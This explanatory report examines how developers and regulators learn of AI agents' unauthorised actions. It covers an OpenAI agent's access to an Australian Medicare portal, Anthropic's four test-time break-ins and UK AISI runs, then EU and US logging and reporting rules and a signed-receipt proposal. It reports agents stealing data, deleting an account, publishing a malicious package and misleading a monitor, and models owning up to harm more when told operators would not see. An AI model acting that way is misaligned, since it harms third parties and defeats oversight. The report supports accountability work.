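Albanese called the breach "unacceptable", and the government set up a task force to investigate it. Officials also began a rapid review of the incident and a wider review of government computer systems. Martin mentions a possible referral to the Australian Federal Police, and in early October the government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law. By then Albanese's tone had softened, and in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) he describes OpenAI as very constructive and open since the disclosure.

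The hearing on 6 October produced apologies and policy commitments, but little new evidence about the portal. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government was already considering requiring such reports, and some US states have set deadlines for them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reported no known finding by the committee as of 10 October. Information Age reported on 1 December that the incident had strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

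The November papers show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. That is ordinary politics, but it gives the government's statement of 24 September the same weakness as OpenAI's. Each side prepared its account after the event, for an audience, with its reputation at stake. Under the distinction in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, an entry recorded by the portal's server on 19 June would deserve more weight than either statement.

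OpenAI may have shared some of the evidence privately. In its email, it offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide "supporting evidence". If the task force has extracts from OpenAI's log, it could compare them with whatever records the server kept, which outsiders cannot do. OpenAI would still have chosen the extracts, much as it chose the first transcripts that METR and Redwood Research received in the Hugging Face investigation.

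### The developer found what the agency had missed

Hugging Face discovered its intruders before OpenAI connected them with its own tests, but in Australia OpenAI identified the breach first. Kwon agreed at the hearing with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Services Australia runs a security centre around the clock, but the agent had entered and left the portal almost three months earlier.

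The agency probably had little to alert it. The agent used a public interface that required no account, on a site built to answer data requests, and its visit may have left only a few unusual log lines among many ordinary ones. OpenAI had the commands and their results in readable form. Anyone who wants to know what an agent did should therefore want the developer to search its own logs, even if they don't trust the developer to report everything it finds.

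Still, OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and testing only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems through its own records and made it public. Otherwise, the Medicare session might have stayed unread among what OpenAI describes as billions of runs. The review goes back to November 2025. Williams reports that it covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs OpenAI more than US$500,000 a day, and that AI models help with the reading. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and immediately alerted staff to review it.

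The company also decides which of its findings to pass on. At first it did not consider the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Its list of Australian sites was still growing in the week before the hearing, when it disclosed another incident involving the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service.

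Other developers' logs may not offer even this much. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems. That finding rests on Anthropic's reading of its own records. Orr could not say whether Anthropic's customers had used its models on such systems, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy, under which it keeps no copy of covered sessions. If an agent run by a customer covered by that policy got into a government portal and the agency missed it, Anthropic would have no transcript to search. The agency would then depend on the customer to have kept a log, read it and reported the access.

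## Developers' reports on their own agents: Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic discovered its agents' break-ins much as OpenAI discovered the Medicare one, by searching old session logs after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which a Claude model had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the first announcement hadn't noticed anything. Without Anthropic's logs, the public would probably never have heard of these cases.

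Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers the fourth and revises Anthropic's explanation of the others.

All four break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by a company called Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

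| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Took control of a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted a user account | Lost access |
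| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems ran, then used a security company's leaked credentials to reach its database | Session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its practice target shut down | Recognised a real company |

The Opus 4.6 version had tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from ending the task.

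### How Anthropic searched its logs

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It checked 141,006 test runs, identified three incidents the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. By comparison, OpenAI took about four weeks to report the Medicare access after documenting it. But some of Anthropic's evidence had been in its logs since April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

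The first search also missed the January incident. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, in a set from runs that had also had internet access. Preparing for METR's investigation therefore improved the record.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

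Finding four known incidents again is a fairly weak test of a search. A search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. These four also came from a single partner's exercises, so a search that finds them might miss an agent that misbehaved in another setting.

What a review finds also depends on which model reads the logs. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 session, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The wider search did find this session, so it doesn't have quite the same weakness, but a model that reads another model's log can evidently be misled by the reasoning in it.

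### What other people's records could confirm

The Mythos 5 case is the easiest to check from outside, because the agent published its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI should have a record of the account, the upload and the removal. Its security systems removed the package automatically, so PyPI had detected a problem before Anthropic contacted it, though it presumably didn't know that an AI agent was responsible. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists malicious packages. An entry there would help establish that the package existed, but not whose agent uploaded it.

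An outsider needs the package's name to look any of this up. Rescana, a security company, pointed out that the July report gave neither a name nor a file hash, which limited independent checking. StepSecurity, which scans packages for malware, found that it fitted the description of the affected security company. It records what packages do in its sandboxes, but it had no name to search for. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that StepSecurity asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not among the victims.

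Anthropic reported in July that the package was available for roughly an hour. In its September assessment it gave a figure of about 90 minutes, which it corrected on 10 September to less than an hour. PyPI's timestamps could settle how long the package was available. To confirm that 15 systems ran the code, an investigator would need logs from the systems' owners, because a download doesn't show what the recipient did with the file. Anthropic believes all of the owners are security vendors that install new packages to test them.

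In the Opus 4.7 case, the best independent evidence would be the company's database and backups. The July report describes this agent as obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but doesn't mention that it deleted a user account. The deletion appears only in the September assessment, which doesn't mark it as new. The company could compare a backup with its live data to find out whether anything else changed.

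The agent also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. The company's sign-up records should show when each account was created. If some don't match any of Anthropic's four runs, either Anthropic has missed a run or somebody else's agents made the same mistake.

Journalists and researchers can't ask the victims for those records, because Anthropic has withheld their names to protect them. That is reasonable, but it leaves Anthropic as the public's main source. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists 16 reports on the case and describes the victims as unidentified companies. Most of those reports presumably rely on Anthropic's posts rather than independent evidence.

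Retelling can also change the story. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape, whereas Anthropic says its models used a connection that was already open. Irregular is the obvious party to check this with, since it should know how it configured the exercises, and it was conducting its own investigation in July. However, it shares responsibility for the mistake, and Anthropic is its client.

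### What only Anthropic's records contain

In July, Anthropic concluded that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It relied largely on the models' chain of thought. This explanation depends on what Anthropic told the models and how they reasoned, which outside records can't show.

By September it no longer trusted that evidence so much. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Two experiments with Mythos 5 help explain the change:

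- Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the session on its own. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the session itself, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1%.
- Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, after adding signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from using the original route.

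The experiments make it hard to accept that the agent was simply mistaken. They don't show that it knew the truth and lied, and Anthropic doesn't claim they do. Anthropic's tests of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't state.

Training may also have made chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Anthropic disclosed in its August post that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic didn't name the affected models in the post.

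To repeat this work, an outsider would need the complete transcripts and a way to run the models. Anthropic has published one of the seven transcripts, the one from Mythos 5. It had promised a lightly redacted version within a week of 30 July, but the transcript appears to have come out with the September assessment, about five weeks late. Readers can use it to repeat part of the first experiment by asking people or another model whether each result looks real, though redactions may have removed some of the clues. They can't repeat the restarts without access to Mythos 5.

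METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. These terms are considerably broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation, but METR still works with records that Anthropic holds and has agreed to show it.

### Who decides that conduct was misaligned?

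In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on the test software and the way the exercises were run than on the models' alignment. In its September assessment, it called the models' actions misaligned and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes this as contradicting the July explanation. Both accounts describe the same main events, so a reader could not have used a receiver's log to decide which explanation to accept.

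An outsider would need both the transcripts and a definition of misalignment to assess the verdict. Recklessness is easier to judge, at least for Opus 4.7, which continued the attack even as its reasoning described the target as a real website with real users. A defender of the model could reply, roughly as Anthropic did in July, that its instructions were to attack something and set no limits on where to look.

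The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since provided evidence from a separate set of runs. AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. It traced them to a cybersecurity challenge it had run 122 times, and found that agents in ten of those runs had taken a total of 19 actions without permission against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that none caused real-world harm.

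AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an unintended connection can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, although AISI's test may have had faults of its own. AISI was reporting on an exercise it had run itself, but it had no obvious reason to make Anthropic's model look worse than it was. Anthropic's September assessment doesn't cover this case, and the company plans to analyse it separately.

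Anthropic's judgement that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" is harder to test, because it covers every action in seven long sessions. In Zhao's terms, an auditor would need complete transcripts and an agreed definition of concealment. The definition matters because the package contained hidden code, which is a kind of concealment from whoever installed it. Anthropic presumably means that the models didn't hide anything from the people overseeing them.

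One of Anthropic's own experiments complicates even that reading. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 session and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers. The figure rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. These answers are a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to look for concealment, but they aren't evidence that the agent hid its actions in the original session, because it gave them when questioned afterwards.

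### OpenAI's running list

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The difference between that total and Anthropic's four doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse, because each total depends on how many sessions the company ran, how well it searched them and how serious an incident had to be before the company published it.

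Both companies have made debatable choices about what to include. OpenAI initially left out the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because it didn't consider it serious enough. Anthropic mentions in its August post that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations, but gives few details because no outside system was compromised. According to its September assessment, Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report and when. Readers would need to see those criteria to tell whether a short list means that few incidents occurred or that few met the bar for reporting.

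Anthropic quickly published the incidents it had found in July, but the January case became public about eight months after it happened. OpenAI's May and June cases also took weeks or months to become public. Anthropic handles corrections better than OpenAI. Its September assessment ends with a dated note that corrects two errors. One correction is that the research model had broken into one system, not several. When OpenAI changed its account of the credentials in the Medicare case, outsiders could see the change only because ABC News had obtained the earlier email.

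### How much an admission is worth

People generally give more weight to a statement that damages the speaker than to one that helps, because hardly anyone would make the damaging statement if it were false. A reader can express this weight as the probability that the company would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that it would if it were false. This ratio is high for "our model broke into three organisations". It is much closer to one for "we found no other serious cases", because a company whose search had missed a serious case would honestly write the same sentence.

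The damaging facts in Anthropic's July report have held up, and several have become worse, but its reassurances have held up less well. There turned out to be a fourth incident, and Anthropic withdrew its view that the problem was mainly operational. Anthropic had also taken some comfort that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later restarted that model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

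It isn't always obvious, however, which statements are against a company's interest. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was partly marketing, and quotes an analyst who mockingly paraphrased it as a boast about outdoing OpenAI. A story about a model that can break into companies advertises its abilities. The July report also lists ways Anthropic's incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's, and in the September assessment Anthropic uses the incidents to support its case for slowing frontier development. But it's hard to see what Anthropic gained from admitting that it had removed some safety-related training from Mythos 5, partly because employees found the resulting version more usable, and that this was probably a mistake. No outsider could have discovered this, and the admission is one of the more believable statements in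 the assessment.

Even a candid admission covers only what the developer has found and chosen to publish. Legal reporting duties can limit that choice, but a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Counting admissions to compare developers also favours those that search least, because a company that never reads its old logs won't find the incidents recorded in them.

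## What the law requires developers to log and report

Most of the incidents described so far became public because a victim noticed something or the developer decided to publish. Several governments have started to require logs, incident reports or audits, so that disclosure is not left to the developer. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging, but they have not taken effect yet.

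The Act assigns duties to *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. In the permit example, the company that sells the agent is the provider and the shopkeeper is the deployer.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 12 requires *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category explained below, to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the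 system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

Other providers have to work out for themselves which events are relevant. An agent's requests to outside systems probably count, since much of the risk comes from them, but the article doesn't mention them. It also doesn't require a record of them from any source except the system, so the log has the weakness that Zhao proved exists in any record with a single writer.

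Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

Each duty covers only the logs that party controls. A shopkeeper who uses an agent hosted by its developer may control no log, so the developer would have to keep the log. If the developer retains nothing, as Anthropic does for customers covered by its zero data retention policy, a customer whose own software holds the log would have to keep it.

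Six months can also be too short. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in in August, by which time a company that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the records of it.

| Party | What it holds | What it can demand under these articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The logs it controls | Notice of serious incidents from the deployer |
| Deployer | The logs it controls | No log from the provider |
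| Public authority | Whatever it obtains from the other two | The provider's logs, on a reasoned request |
| Receiving party | Only what its own systems happened to record | No log from anyone |

Article 21 gives the authority a right to the provider's logs. The authority must treat what it receives as confidential, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. If the council suspected that an agent had misused its permit form, it could complain to the authority, which might obtain the log. The council would have no right under these articles to read the log, and no provider has to send the council a record of what its agent did on the council's system. The council would probably have to sue and ask a court to order disclosure.

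### Whether a general-purpose agent is covered

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include agents, but its logging rules apply only to agents that count as high-risk.

A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or helping the police assess evidence. Filling in a street-trading form for a shopkeeper doesn't appear to be covered by either annex.

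However, whether an agent is high-risk depends on the uses its provider intends, and a general-purpose agent has many. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent ranking job applicants. On that reading, many office agents would need logs, even for sessions as harmless as the permit application. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind anyone even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could also avoid the high-risk classification by narrowing the uses it advertises, without changing what the agent can do.

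The logging rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through Annex I. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

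Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Developers revise their agents so often that the exemption may not cover any one product for long, but someone will have to decide which revisions are significant.

### Reporting serious incidents

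Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report *serious incidents*. The Act defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent reading some files on a statistics server would probably not count as a serious incident, even if it had broken in.

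The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report an incident after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The provider itself then investigates the incident, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

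These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to learn of one. The Medicare breach illustrates this, although it was outside the article's scope because it involved an internal model and an Australian website. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. A 15-day limit starting then would have brought its notice forward by about two weeks, but would not have shortened the almost eight weeks before that date.

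The amendment postponed the articles that define high-risk systems but not Article 73, which still starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A duty to report on high-risk systems therefore formally takes effect more than a year before the rules for classifying them, and few companies are likely to report under it before December 2027. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on Article 73, but the European Commission was still taking comments on a draft that November.

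Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to file one.

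The RubyGems incident was an early test of the reporting rule. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI may therefore have broken the rule or judged that it didn't apply. The Office knew about the incident because outsiders had already found the packages, so the case doesn't show that the Office would learn of incidents only the developer could discover.

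The Hugging Face intrusion raises the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Article 2 is one likely difficulty, because it exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Agents that were supposed to stay in a sandbox but ended up inside another company's servers don't clearly fit either category.

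### What the AI Office can obtain

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's break-ins, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

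The 2026 amendment gives the Office further powers over AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, that made the underlying model. Most agents sold by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would fit that description, apart from certain regulated products and official uses. Providers of such systems will send their Article 73 reports to the Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The Office can also:

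- ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by a formal decision, which it may not;
- order a company to preserve data and documents, or to give access to its systems and explain them;
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files;
- appoint independent experts and auditors to assist it.

A company that ignores a formal decision risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The power to impose these penalties puts an authority in a much stronger position than METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion on terms OpenAI had agreed to. An order to preserve data could also stop the routine deletion of logs.

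Even so, officials would be reading the developer's records. The amendment doesn't require them to compare those with a receiving party's logs, though a careful investigator would. The right of entry also applies only within the EU, and many of the records are in the United States. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so Hugging Face, for example, could not expect it to hand over OpenAI's transcripts for a damages claim. If the Office finds a breach, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision, which is all that most outsiders would ever read of the evidence.

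### Standards for what a log contains

Article 12 leaves open what most logs must contain, and technical standards are supposed to specify it. If the EU adopts a standard as a *harmonised* one, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the part of the Act it covers. A narrow standard could therefore determine what most companies log in practice.

Zhao checked the status of the two main candidate standards in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage on 28 August. prEN 18229-1, the logging part of a European standard on trustworthy AI, was still awaiting approval. Zhao did not have access to either text, so it is unclear whether either standard requires a second writer.

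AIMS, the IETF's public draft on agent identity, requires implementations to protect audit records so that tampering shows, and to include at least seven fields in each record. These fields include the action the agent requested but not its *arguments*, the values that determine its effect. For the disputed email tx-23, a record with only these fields could show that the agent asked to send an email, but not who the recipient was. For the permit application, it could show that the agent submitted a form, but not what it entered. The council's database has the entered values, but an auditor would have nothing in such a log to check them against.

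An operator can record more than the minimum, and OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends logging arguments. However, arguments often include personal data, which the log would then duplicate. Logging a hash of the values instead would reduce that problem and still allow a comparison, although anyone could recover a short or predictable value by hashing guesses.

AIMS also lets each operator set the policy an agent must follow and the test for compliance. It is a work in progress with no legal force. Zhao recommends that standards bodies ask every operator to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Zhao's recommendation is the only one of these measures that could expose an action the agent never logged.

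### Reports and audits in the United States

American states have focused on incident reports and published safety plans, and have left developers to decide how to log. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, describes the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

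SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody and almost certainly falls outside the definition. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies.

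California lets members of the public report incidents through the same channel as developers, so a website owner with good logs could give the state evidence that no developer had selected. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so another victim of the same agents couldn't use that law to obtain them. An owner who found only a few strange requests would also have trouble showing that they met the law's definition of an incident.

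Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report, names six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against for the first month.

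| Rule | Who checks | Whose records the outsider works from |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A state office | The developer's report, or a member of the public's own evidence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The state | The developer's report |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Presumably the developer's |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Presumably the developer's |

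An independent auditor can still have to rely on the company's own records. Financial auditors partly solve this by writing to a client's bank and customers and comparing the replies with the accounts. An AI auditor could similarly ask a sample of websites, or companies like Cloudflare, for their records of a developer's traffic. The Illinois audits would be much more useful to receiving parties if auditors did this, especially for test runs, in which the developers' agents were not supposed to reach any outside system.

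### What aviation investigators have

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation after an air accident in the United States, rather than the airline. Federal regulations (49 CFR Part 830) require the airline to notify the Board immediately and to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its maintenance records until the Board takes custody or releases them. The Board reads the recorders in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer contribute staff and expertise, but the Board decides what the evidence shows and publishes the findings.

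The airline owns the flight recorder, so the recorder is not strictly an independent source. But regulators specify what it must record, and the crew can't edit the data. Air traffic controllers also keep radar data and radio recordings, which investigators can compare with the recorder's data, much as an auditor would compare an agent's log with a website's.

This works partly because of legal rules that AI regulators could copy. The Board can compel companies to produce evidence. Its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct it. International rules determine which country investigates, but no comparable rules exist for when an agent run in one country breaks into a server in another.

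Other reasons are harder to copy. A crash is obvious, so the Board doesn't rely on the airline to discover that one has happened, whereas Services Australia relied on OpenAI to discover its incident. Wreckage and recorders are physical objects that an investigator can take away, but an agent's transcripts may be spread across systems the developer needs to keep running.

Aviation's records have gaps as well. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. Boeing had no record of the factory work that had left the panel without its bolts, so the National Transportation Safety Board could not use its legal powers to obtain one.

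METR has asked for something closer to this system for AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and outsiders to lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at major developers. The investigators would need full transcripts and interviews with staff. They would also need to search the training data and run the models themselves to find out whether the behaviour recurs and what in training produced it.

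After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators found that the main model was no longer available. A duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to cover the model as well as its logs.

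## A proposal: receipts signed by the service the agent calls

Under most of the laws just described, outsiders still rely on the developer's records. In May 2026 Figuera, an independent researcher, proposed that the services an agent calls should keep records too. Each service would sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Figuera named the protocol Sello, Spanish for "seal" or "stamp". In Web Bot Auth, by contrast, the agent's side signs its requests.

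Figuera compares the arrangement to Apple's network for finding lost objects. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its position in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt. In Sello, the agent corresponds to the tag and the services to the phones.

### The parties and what each can do

Figuera's design has four parties:

- The *owner* is the person or company the agent works for, such as the shopkeeper. The owner keeps a private key that decrypts receipts.
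- The *agent* presents a token, a signed file showing that it may act for the owner. Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely, along with the operator's computers, network and logs.
- The *service* is whatever the agent calls, such as a shop's ordering system. It holds its own signing key, which the attacker does not have. At least one of the services the agent calls must be honest.
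- The *public log* stores the encrypted receipts. Anyone can read the log or submit entries to it, including the attacker, but reading a receipt's contents takes the owner's key.

The owner and the operator are different parties in this design. The shopkeeper rents an agent from a company and wants to check the company's account of what the agent did.

The design also relies on two parties that Figuera doesn't count among the four. One issues the tokens, and the other runs a registry that matches services to their public keys. If the company that runs the agent also issued the tokens, it could put its own encryption key in them, and the shopkeeper couldn't read the receipts.

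### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the shopkeeper asks the agent to buy one market awning from an online wholesaler, and the agent orders two.

1. Before any of this, the issuer creates the agent's token. It includes the shopkeeper's public encryption key and can list the logs to use. The issuer signs the whole token.
2. The agent sends the order and the token to the wholesaler. The wholesaler's server checks the issuer's signature and reads the shopkeeper's key from the token.
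3. The server accepts or refuses the order and fills in a receipt.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the shopkeeper's public key.
5. It adds a short unencrypted header and signs the header and the encrypted receipt together. The header identifies the wholesaler's key, the log, and the token by its hash.
6. It sends the signed entry to the log, which returns a proof that it has added the entry. The server can do this in the background after answering the agent.
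7. Later, the shopkeeper's software hashes the token and asks the log for every entry with that hash.
8. For each entry, it checks the log's proof, finds the wholesaler's public key in the registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

Let *b* be the contents of the receipt and *h* the header. The server encrypts the contents as *c* = Enc(*k*<sub>owner</sub>, *b*), signs the header and the encrypted contents as *s* = Sign(*k*<sub>service</sub>, *h* ‖ *c*), where ‖ joins two pieces of data, and publishes *h*, *c* and *s*. Anyone can therefore check that the wholesaler signed the entry without being able to read its contents.

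Figuera presents the key inside the token as the main novelty. A wholesaler has no directory for looking up whose agent is calling. It also can't safely ask the agent for a key, because a compromised agent could supply the wrong one. When the key is inside the token, replacing it invalidates the issuer's signature.

The receipt itself is short:

| Field | Value for this purchase |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A value derived from the token |
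| Action type | Create an order |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the order for two awnings |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the wholesaler's confirmation |
| Result | Success (the alternatives are error and denied) |
| Time | When the order arrived, by the wholesaler's clock |
| Optional fields | Anything the wholesaler adds, such as an order number |

### How the public log works

The log is a *Merkle tree*, in which a single hash depends on every entry. Take a log with four receipts, and let *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub> be their hashes. The log hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the results:

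- *h*<sub>12</sub> = H(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>)
- *h*<sub>34</sub> = H(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>)
- root = H(*h*<sub>12</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>34</sub>)

If the awning receipt is the third entry, the log proves that it is in the tree by supplying *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub>. The shopkeeper's software hashes the receipt, combines it with those two values and checks that the result equals the root. A change to any of the four receipts would produce a different root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million receipts needs only 20 hashes.

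The log's operator could still cheat by keeping two trees and giving different people different roots. To guard against this, independent parties called *witnesses* check that each new tree only adds to the old one before they sign its root. The shopkeeper's software accepts only a root that the witnesses have signed. Logs of this kind already exist for the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers.

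The log also adds its own time to each entry. This matters if somebody steals the wholesaler's key, because the thief can write any date inside a forged receipt but can't backdate the log's entry. Figuera therefore has the owner reject any receipt that entered the log at or after the time the registry gives for the key's revocation. Receipts logged earlier stay valid.

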